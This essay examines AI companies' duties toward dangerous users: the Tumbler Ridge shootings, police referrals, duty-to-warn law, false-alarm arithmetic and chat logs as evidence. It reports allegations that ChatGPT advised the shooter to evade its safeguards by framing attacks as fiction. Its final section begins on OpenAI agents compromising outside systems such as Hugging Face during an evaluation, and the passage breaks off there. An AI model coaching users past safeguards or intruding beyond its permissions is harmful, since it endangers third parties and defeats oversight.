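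On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which puts it under the DSA's strictest rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, OpenAI had reported at least 45 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU and has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions over the coming months.

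The designation adds duties to assess and reduce risks to society. But the DSA treats search engines and online platforms separately, so the designation alone does not give banned ChatGPT users the rights in Articles 20 and 21. Someone in France who loses an account over a private chat can use the company's own appeal process, and can sue if the ban broke the contract or the law, but probably cannot insist on a review by an Article 21 body.

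## When a company should tell the police about a user

Closing an account keeps a user away from one AI model, but it does little to protect anyone the user is planning to attack. To protect them, the company may have to make a police referral, which means giving the police information about a user without a legal demand. American companies must report child abuse material they find, but no general federal law requires them to report a user who seems to be planning violence, so they mostly decide for themselves whether to do it.

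### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

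OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not alert the police. It has said that the shooter opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, as The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not gone to the police.

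OpenAI says its threshold for calling the police was higher than its threshold for banning a user, and that these conversations met only the threshold for a ban. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, it had said that it "may" refer a case to the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that its leaders chose only to ban the account. They also allege that the design of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. According to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (Jung, 2026), a column by a South Korean lawyer, OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Jung points out that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who decided not to tell the police, or whether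 telling them would have prevented the killings.

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California in April and thirty more in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school board then brought their own case on 21 September. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other things, and a court order changing how the company handles violent conversations.

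OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of any of these cases. It has asked the U.S. court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). It is also asking a court in British Columbia to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI can consistently accept the province's courts and object to a particular order, but both moves could delay outside examination of its decision.

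On 3 December a judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly because of the continuing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. The Canadian Press reported that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it.

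The order fits Loader and Walker's view that public authority brings out facts a company would have kept to itself. The conversations should show how alarming the shooter's messages were, though perhaps not how OpenAI's employees assessed them. The order does not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

### What the companies do now

OpenAI set out its current policy in April 2026 in *Our commitment to community safety*. It says it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", whereas it previously said only that it "may" do so. A conversation can meet this standard even if the user does not spell out a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI also promised to give the country's police a direct point of contact and to work further on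 how it judges whether a risk is imminent and credible.

The word "imminent" is a problem because someone planning an attack months ahead may not pose an imminent danger in the ordinary sense, yet the police can do most when they have months to act. The Tumbler Ridge shootings came eight months after the ban. OpenAI's flexibility about timing may help, but reviewers still have to decide whether an attack is imminent without knowing when it would happen.

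On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about him, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

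He denies guilt. His lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, which might have shown whether he was discussing a plan or a story. Judging by the dates, he was detained around 20 June, so OpenAI probably made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not listed the figures it will include.

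Anthropic has published less about its referrals. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two from press accounts:

- On a Friday in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned him. He told a local news site that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him.
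- About six weeks later, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, employees read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. He does not think Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case.

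The San Francisco case fits Shearing and Stenning's idea of a "client-defined" mandate, because Anthropic was protecting its own staff. The Florida and Brazilian cases count against it, because the people at risk had no connection to the company. Since Tumbler Ridge, though, developers also risk lawsuits and bad publicity if they stay silent, so they no longer refer strangers' cases purely out of public spirit.

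### The argument from *Tarasoff*

British Columbia's first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has held an AI company to a duty to warn. The claim starts from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision.

In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at his university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. A court later ruled that her parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her.

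The argument for a duty runs roughly as follows:

1. People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.
2. A therapist has a special relationship with a patient.
3. The therapist concluded, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that the patient posed a serious danger of violence.
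4. The therapist could tell who was in danger.
5. Protecting that person matters more than keeping the patient's confidence.
6. The therapist therefore had to take reasonable steps to protect the victim, such as warning her or calling the police.

To apply this to OpenAI, a court would have to accept that the company has a special relationship with its users. OpenAI is more like a telephone company than a clinic in that it offers users no treatment and its employees never meet them. Unlike a telephone company, it takes part in the conversation through its chatbot, decides which subjects are allowed, and has staff read the alarming parts. Those facts are a better basis for a duty than any likeness to therapy, and they suggest a narrower duty that would begin when an employee reviews an account rather than when the user signs up.

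The third premise is harder to carry over. A therapist can ask questions, watch the patient's reactions and arrange another appointment, but a reviewer has only text, which may come from a novelist or from someone using another person's account. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If so, reviewers cannot safely clear a user just because a conversation looks like fiction.

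A company's limited knowledge of a user is a good objection to a broad duty to report users to the police, but it may not help OpenAI much in this case. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own reviewers recommended calling the police. If they did, the people who had read the conversations thought they knew enough to justify a report.

The fourth premise may cause British Columbia more trouble. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and did so soon after the county released him. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police or parents, because he had not threatened anyone identifiable. British Columbia will probably need evidence that the shooter was more specific about the intended victims, or a reason to treat OpenAI differently from the county.

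Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for OpenAI than for a therapist because its published policy already allows referrals to the police, though American law limits what it may disclose voluntarily. But the "should have concluded" standard is far more demanding for a company with so many users, which could meet it only by searching everyone's conversations, while a therapist already listens to each patient.

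Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must show that a referral would probably have changed the outcome. *Tarasoff* is an uncomfortable precedent here because the psychologist called the police and they let Poddar go. The police in British Columbia would have had eight months to act, but might not have found grounds to do so.

The argument best supports a narrow duty. A company should tell the police when its trained reviewers conclude that a user seriously threatens someone's life, unless it has a good reason not to. The argument is much weaker support for a duty to find every such user.

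### The company that does not look

A narrow duty to tell the police, which begins when an employee reads a threat, creates a perverse incentive because a company can avoid it most easily by employing no one to read conversations. Jung observes that a company that screens conversations for danger may end up with more responsibility than one that doesn't.

British Columbia also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and then did so carelessly. A company that had made no such promise could not be held liable on that claim.

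The incentive has limits, because developers need to scan for hackers and fraudsters anyway, and some of the claims against OpenAI do not depend on whether it looked at users' conversations. For example, the province also argues that ChatGPT's design was defective, and a company that ignored its users' conversations might find it harder to defend against that claim. But a developer could keep its fraud detection and quietly cut back its monitoring for violence.

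One answer is to require large developers to monitor conversations. Companies would no longer benefit from not knowing what users say, but the government would be ordering them to monitor private conversations, which is now their choice. Another answer is to protect companies from liability if they act reasonably. California later did this for therapists, who are not liable under *Tarasoff* if they make reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. But if an AI company had to call the police to be protected, it would have a reason to report almost everyone.

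A better rule would also protect a reasonable decision not to refer a user to the police. Jung recommends that companies settle in advance what evidence justifies going outside the company and who decides, and that they keep a tamper-proof record of each decision. A court could then judge a company on whether it followed a sensible procedure. Some companies would follow the procedure mechanically, but they would still have to record their reasons for not referring a user.

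### Why most alarms would be false

Real threats are rare, so even accurate software will flag mostly harmless people. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,200 are seriously planning to hurt someone. Its detection software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 1,080 dangerous users and about 1.2 million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

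Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They refer 90% of the real threats (972) and 1% of the false alarms (about 12,000) to the police. The police receive roughly 13,000 referrals, of which about 7.5% involve real threats. The company still misses 228 of the 1,200 dangerous users. If each review took five minutes, the work would take about 50 full-time reviewers a year.

Odds make it easier to see what drives the result. Before any screening, the odds that a given user is dangerous are about one to a million. The software is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (90% divided by 0.1%), and the reviewers are 90 times as likely to pass on a real threat as a false alarm (90% divided by 1%). Multiplying these together gives

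$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 900 \times 90 = 0.081,$$

or about one right referral for every twelve wrong ones.

The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, where stricter reviewers also discard more real threats.

| Assumption changed | Real threats referred | False alarms referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% |
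| Software catches every real threat | 1,080 | 12,000 | 8.3% |
| Ten times as many real threats | 9,720 | 12,000 | 45% |
| A tenth as many real threats | 97 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% | 972 | 1,200 | 45% |
| Reviewers pass on 5% of false alarms | 972 | 60,000 | 1.6% |
| Reviewers pass on 0.1% of false alarms and 50% of real threats | 540 | 1,200 | 31% |

Cutting false alarms makes referrals much more accurate, while catching every real threat barely helps. Stricter review also makes them much more accurate, but the company then misses 660 dangerous users instead of 228 (last row).

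Reviewers may also do worse than the example assumes. The harmless conversations they see are ones the software flagged as dangerous, and whatever caused that error may mislead a person too.

OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than the 13,000 in the example. Its threshold may be much stricter than that of the imaginary reviewers, real threats may be rarer, or its software may miss more of them. Any of these could explain the difference, so we can't tell from the total how many of the referrals were right.

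### What a wrong decision costs

Missing a real threat can lead to deaths, as it may have in Tumbler Ridge. But correctly referring a user to the police does not always save a life, because many people who make serious threats never act on them and the police cannot stop everyone who would.

Suppose one in ten of the 972 dangerous users in the example would have attacked someone, and the police stop half of those attacks. The referrals then prevent about 49 attacks, with roughly 250 mistaken referrals for each one prevented. Many people would accept that if a mistake meant a polite phone call, but far fewer would if it meant armed officers at the door or weeks in jail.

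A mistaken referral can do harm even when the police behave well. Officers may arrive knowing only that a technology company thinks someone is planning a murder, and a frightened or mentally ill person may react badly. Referrals also give malicious people a new way to harm someone, by getting into that person's account and typing a threat to draw the police.

Some people may stop confiding in chatbots altogether. In its earlier post, OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT as a reason for not referring users at risk of self-harm to the police. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may need privacy just as much. If that person stops confiding in the chatbot, the company loses both its warning and its chance to steer them towards help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* similarly argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment and that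 violence might increase. Poddar did not go back to therapy after the police questioned him.

It is hard to say how large this effect would be for AI. Most users have probably never read a referral policy, and news of arrests may deter more people than the policy does.

The burden would also fall unequally. Cooper-Knock and colleagues' work on people who are "over policed and under protected" suggests that the same referral could bring a helpful visit in one neighbourhood and a dangerous one in another. The differences between countries are even larger, and a developer with users worldwide has to consider whether a foreign police force will investigate a threat fairly or use it as an excuse to punish a critic. OpenAI's total does not show where its referrals went, so outsiders cannot check for either problem.

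A company should match its action to the strength of its evidence. An alarm that is right 7.5% of the time can justify interrupting a conversation to offer help, because a harmless user loses very little, but it is not enough to justify an arrest. If the company goes to the police, it should send the surrounding conversation, including the model's replies, and explain what it doesn't know, so that officers can decide whether to start with a phone call.

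### Canada's proposed rules

In June 2026, Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would cover both helping users in crisis and telling the police about them. The bill would require large chatbot services to interrupt a conversation as soon as a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt themselves or anyone else, and to direct the user to crisis help that includes a human being.

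The bill would also create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force. The guidelines would cover cases where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's because it requires only suspicion of a risk and does not mention imminence. Read literally, it could cover a very large number of angry conversations. The Commission would have to consider privacy, equality and freedom of expression, so it might set a narrower test.

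These would be guidelines, so the bill would not outright require companies to call the police. It would not require them to search for harmful content either, so much of Jung's paradox would remain. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

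Critics worry that the bill will instead make companies overcautious. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a commentary in the Epoch Times, attributes this to the size of the penalties combined with unclear duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the highest administrative penalties at 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with larger fines for the most serious offences. The worry about overcaution is weaker for police referrals than for the bill's firm duties, but a company's lawyers may well treat official guidelines as compulsory, especially if a court could later use them to decide what was reasonable.

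The bill is not yet law. On 5 December it was still before a parliamentary committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Under Bill C-34, a social network that takes down content inciting violence must keep it for a year, but the part on chatbots has no equivalent. An amendment adding one would help. If a developer banned someone and deleted the conversations, police who became concerned eight months later might not be able to read them.

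The bill would also make chatbot companies tell the Commission their criteria for referrals, how many they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It does not expressly require them to say how many turned out to be justified. Companies would need help from the police to report that number, since they often have no way of knowing what officers found.

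## Company records as evidence in court

When a company reports a user to the police, its employees have judged the user's conversation by the company's own rules. To use that conversation at trial, a prosecutor has to convince a judge that the record is genuine and a jury that it helps prove a crime. The defence can contest both claims.

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) found 12 American court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number may be much higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect. An AI company contacted the authorities first in only a handful of publicly known criminal cases.

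### How the police get a conversation

Suspects often hand over their phones voluntarily. Police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation.

Police can also search a device under a warrant. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to work out a defence strategy. The FBI seized the resulting documents from his home, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Heppner argued that they were confidential, like a client's conversations with a lawyer. The judge disagreed, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use it. A jury convicted him in May 2026.

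In *United States v. Bauer* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California threw out the contents of a suspect's phone because he had given up the passcode involuntarily and before any *Miranda* warning. But it kept the ChatGPT queries that FBI agents had photographed on his computer screen. The dispute was about police conduct and did not involve the AI company.

Investigators can also serve a warrant on the company. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal warrant of this kind. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts and some of the answers. The government asked OpenAI whose account these exchanges came from, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was narrow enough because it sought one user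 whom the agents already had good reason to suspect. She worries about later warrants that seek everyone who typed a particular prompt.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave governments data from more than 80 accounts, over four times as many as a year earlier.

None of these methods works if the record is gone. American police can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant. Civil courts can order much broader preservation. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge told OpenAI to keep even temporary chats that it used to delete after 30 days, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* reports that OpenAI later had to give the other side 20 million logs with identifying details removed.

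### Turning a log into evidence

A prosecutor first has to authenticate the log, which means offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the prosecutor says it is. This standard is low. A company employee can certify in writing that the system produced the log in the normal way, or an examiner can certify that a copy has the same hash as the original. Neither certificate identifies the person at the keyboard, so the prosecutor needs other evidence for that.

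Prosecutors may also need a live witness. The Constitution gives defendants the right to question people whose statements serve as testimony against them. A routine log probably doesn't count as testimony. But if a company's reviewer wrote to the police that a user was planning a murder, and prosecutors wanted the jury to read the letter, the reviewer would probably have to appear in court.

The Palisades Fire case shows several of these steps. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a small fire above Los Angeles on 1 January 2025, which flared up again six days later and killed 12 people. Clough (2026) reports in *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* that investigators found ChatGPT images of a burning city on his phone, and that a judge refused to suppress the evidence they had found under their warrants.

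The judge barred prosecutors from showing the jury the images, which Rinderknecht's lawyer had called "very, very prejudicial", according to Associated Press' *Judge bars certain evidence from the trial of the man accused* (2026). But jurors could read the prompts Rinderknecht had typed. A federal agent who had helped retrieve the data presented them, and the defence questioned the agent's experience, according to News Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* (2026). The agent also testified that, shortly after police served a search warrant, Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT how to delete his video messages from iCloud, according to MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026).

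The prompts were weak evidence that he had lit the fire, since they were months old and plenty of people ask for violent pictures. Phone data that placed him on the hillside was much more direct evidence. The first trial ended without a verdict, with ten jurors in favour of acquittal, according to Associated Press' *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (2026). A second jury convicted him in November, as Associated Press' *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026) reports. Juries don't give reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompts mattered.

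### When half the conversation is missing

In May 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. The local deputy who reviewed the logs saw two months of Zhou's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, according to The Daily Wire. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI complained that his client's records also lacked ChatGPT's replies.

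Zhou had also sent the woman anonymous texts, so the case against him did not depend on the logs alone. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, so no jury considered what the missing replies might have shown. In a closer case, they could matter a great deal, because they might show that the user was writing a story or that the chatbot had suggested the idea. American courts let a defendant insist that the jury see the rest of a misleading extract, but the defendant has to obtain it first.

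A chatbot's replies can also be evidence about the company that runs it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI gave police a user account that it believed belonged to the suspect. Florida later opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to eWeek's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*, press reports contained the suspect's questions but not ChatGPT's full answers, which made it hard to judge whether ChatGPT had helped him.

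Sometimes the message is itself the alleged crime. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that the woman in Bonita Springs who told Claude she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office faces a charge under a Florida law on written threats. That law applies to a threat sent in a way that lets another person view it. She said she used Claude as a diary, but prosecutors can point out that Anthropic's reviewers read the messages. If that argument succeeds, a company's decision to have employees read conversations could help make a private outburst a felony.

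### What each decision-maker has to be sure of

A threat analyst, a civil judge and a criminal jury could read the same log and reach different conclusions without making a mistake, because each needs a different amount of proof.

| Decision | Proof required | Who can challenge it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A company names a group in a threat report | Whatever the company means by terms such as "high confidence" | Colleagues, and outsiders after publication |
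| A judge issues a search warrant | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence | The judge, without hearing from the suspect |
| A civil court rules for a company | More likely than not | The other side, if it appears |
| A criminal court convicts | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt on every part of the offence | The defendant, with a lawyer |

A prosecutor also has to prove that a particular person did the act, usually with a particular intent. By contrast, an analyst's report can be useful even if it attributes the act only to "a Russian-speaking group", and a company can win a civil case against unnamed defendants who never appear.

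Analysts can also consider anything they find, but a judge may exclude evidence that is likely to inflame the jury. An analyst studying Rinderknecht would have had no reason to ignore the pictures of a burning city.

### When a private search needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a company's employees do not need a warrant to read a user's conversations on their own initiative, and the police can use what the employees find.

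The Supreme Court applied this principle broadly in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). Private detectives working for an oil company had broken into an employee's office, forced open his desk and blown the door off his safe, according to *The Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons*. The papers they found went to a federal prosecutor, and the Court let him keep them because the government had played no part in the break-in.

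*United States v. Jacobsen* (Stevens, 1984) set out the modern rule that the government needs a warrant, or some recognised exception, when it goes significantly beyond a private search. Federal Express employees examined a damaged package, found white powder and called in a federal agent, whose test showed that it was cocaine. The Court held that the agent needed no warrant, because he was free to look again at what the employees had already seen, and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

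The rule changes if the private searcher acts as the government's agent. Courts generally ask whether the government encouraged the search and whether the searcher was mainly trying to help the police. Companies that scan for their own commercial reasons usually count as private. In 1989, however, the Supreme Court treated railway companies' drug tests under federal regulations as government searches. A law requiring AI developers to monitor conversations could therefore give defendants a new ground for excluding the results. American law avoids this problem for child abuse images by requiring companies to report those they find but not to search for them.

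### Files that nobody at the company opened

Companies have screened for child abuse images longer than for most other crimes, so courts have had time to consider how the private search rule applies to software.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the centre was a governmental body or at least the government's agent, because federal law gave it special duties and powers. Its analyst had also gone further than AOL, which had not opened the email. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

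*United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021) concerned files that neither the company nor the centre had opened. Google's software reported four of Wilson's images because they matched images that Google employees had viewed before. A police officer then looked at them without a warrant (Justia, *United States v. Wilson*, 2021). The Ninth Circuit held that he needed one because he learned more from viewing the images than Google had learned from the match. Wilson's lawyer told Bloomberg Law that a hash match conveys far less information than the picture itself (*Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy*).

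The trial judge had found a "virtual certainty" that the files were the ones a Google employee had already seen, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had accepted similar arguments in 2018 and 2020, reasoning that opening a matched file tells the police almost nothing new. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in 2024 but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

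### A chat that only a classifier has flagged

A flagged chat is a harder case for the police than a matched image. A hash match means a file is almost certainly identical to one a person has already examined, whereas a classifier's flag means only that the words, which nobody may have read before, resemble a category such as violent threats.

A closer comparison is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walter v. United States*, a 1980 case about misdelivered boxes of film. Employees of the company that received the boxes read their explicit labels and called the FBI, whose agents watched the films without a warrant. The Court held that the agents needed one, even though the labels gave a good idea of what was inside. A classifier's flag is similar to those labels, but probably less reliable.

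The police should therefore need a warrant to read a flagged chat that nobody at the company has read, even under the reasoning of the Fifth and Sixth Circuits. They can read any messages that a company reviewer has already read without a warrant. The case is harder if a reviewer reads ten alarming messages and the company sends two months of conversation, but *Ackerman* suggests that the police need a warrant for the messages the reviewer did not read.

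Prosecutors may reply that users have no privacy to protect, because AI companies warn users that employees may read their chats. Courts have generally protected email even though providers can scan it, which is a good argument for protecting chats too. Defendants could also argue trespass. Since 2012 the Supreme Court has also treated a trespass to obtain information as a search, and *The Private Search Doctrine After Jones* argues that *Jacobsen* is irrelevant to that test. In *Ackerman*, Judge Neil Gorsuch relied partly on the trespass test when he compared opening an email to opening someone's post.

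Requiring a warrant would rarely hinder police much. A detailed flag could help to justify one, and police can act without a warrant when a life is in immediate danger. Companies whose employees read a chat before referring it already spare the police most of this trouble, but the practice means more people read private conversations.

### Disclosure in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally bars covered providers from revealing the contents of customers' communications. One exception lets a provider give them to the government without a judge's approval if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The Attorney General must report to Congress each year on the emergency disclosures the Justice Department receives, including those in cases it closed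 without charges. The report need not cover disclosures made directly to local police.

It is unclear whether the Act covers AI chats. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or that store and process customers' data. An AI chat has only one human participant, so it may not fit the first category. It fits the second better, but that category protects the contents only if the provider has little right to use them for other purposes, and some AI companies train models on chats. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used customers' content for their own business. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* also calls the law on access to chat records "unsettled".

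If the Act does not apply, a company's own policy matters much more. An Anthropic support page allows disclosure without legal process in an emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death" (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). Anthropic's privacy policy is broader. It lets the company share data to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", while a threat to property alone would not meet the Act's emergency test.

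European law turns this permission into a duty for some services. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, even if the crime is not imminent. As with the rules on bans, it is arguable whether a private chatbot counts as a hosting service. The same law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so a service that doesn't look for such information has less to report.

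### Experts who work for private firms

Some evidence needs an expert to interpret it, and many experts work for companies that sell forensic services or software. In a 2024 murder case in Washington State, the defence offered a phone video that its expert had sharpened with AI. The prosecution's forensic analyst said the software had added detail that was not in the original. The judge excluded the video because forensic video analysts did not accept the method.

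Vendors also sell AI-generated findings to the police. Cybercheck, a product of the Canadian firm Global Intelligence, applies machine learning to public data to place suspects near crime scenes. Its founder has testified for the prosecution in murder trials. In some other cases, prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck reports after defence lawyers questioned how the product worked.

Federal judges must check that an expert's methods are reliable before the expert can testify. A party might avoid that check by offering a program's conclusion without calling an expert. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold the program's output to the same standard.

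The proposed rule has stalled. The judiciary's advisory committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the committee above it sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

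The rule would have little effect on an ordinary chat log, because a record of what someone typed is not an expert opinion. It could matter if prosecutors wanted to show a jury a classifier's finding that a user was "planning violence" without calling a witness who could explain it.

### What a defendant can inspect

American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and a defendant can inspect relevant documents that the government holds. These rules don't normally cover records that only the AI developer holds, because the developer is not part of the government.

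The defendant can ask the court for a subpoena, but in federal cases usually has to identify specific documents that are relevant and admissible. This is hard for someone who doesn't know what the classifier recorded or whether a reviewer disagreed with it. If the Stored Communications Act covers chats, the defendant can still obtain their own conversations by consenting to the disclosure. But most courts have read the Act as barring defence subpoenas for the contents of other people's accounts, although the police can get those contents with a warrant. A defendant who says someone else ran the operation may therefore be unable to get the conversations that would prove it.

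Companies can also object that their software is a trade secret. Courts have disagreed in cases involving TrueAllele, a commercial program for interpreting mixed DNA samples. In 2015 a California court refused to make the vendor reveal its source code, while in 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access under confidentiality terms. The New Jersey approach is better because a court order can protect the vendor's secret while letting the defence look for mistakes.

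But a defendant does not always need to inspect the classifier. If the jury can read the threats for itself, the classifier worked like an anonymous tip, and its error rate has little bearing on guilt. A judge could then reasonably refuse to let the defence inspect it.

Inspection matters much more when the company's analysis is what connects the defendant to the crime. Suppose a developer used the marker method proposed by Chocron and colleagues to trace a scam call to an account. A large search could also match many innocent conversations, but a defendant who saw only the match to their own account would not know about the others. The defence would need to know how many sessions the developer searched, how many matched and how it chose between them.

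If the company will not provide this, the judge can exclude the evidence. A federal judge did so in 2016, when the FBI refused to disclose the full code it had used to identify visitors to a child abuse site. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year rather than reveal it.

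## Investigating incidents caused by developers' own AI agents

When a developer investigates an agent incident, it is examining its own product and often its own employees' decisions. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised outside systems during an evaluation. The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### Two companies investigate one intrusion

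OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give the dates:

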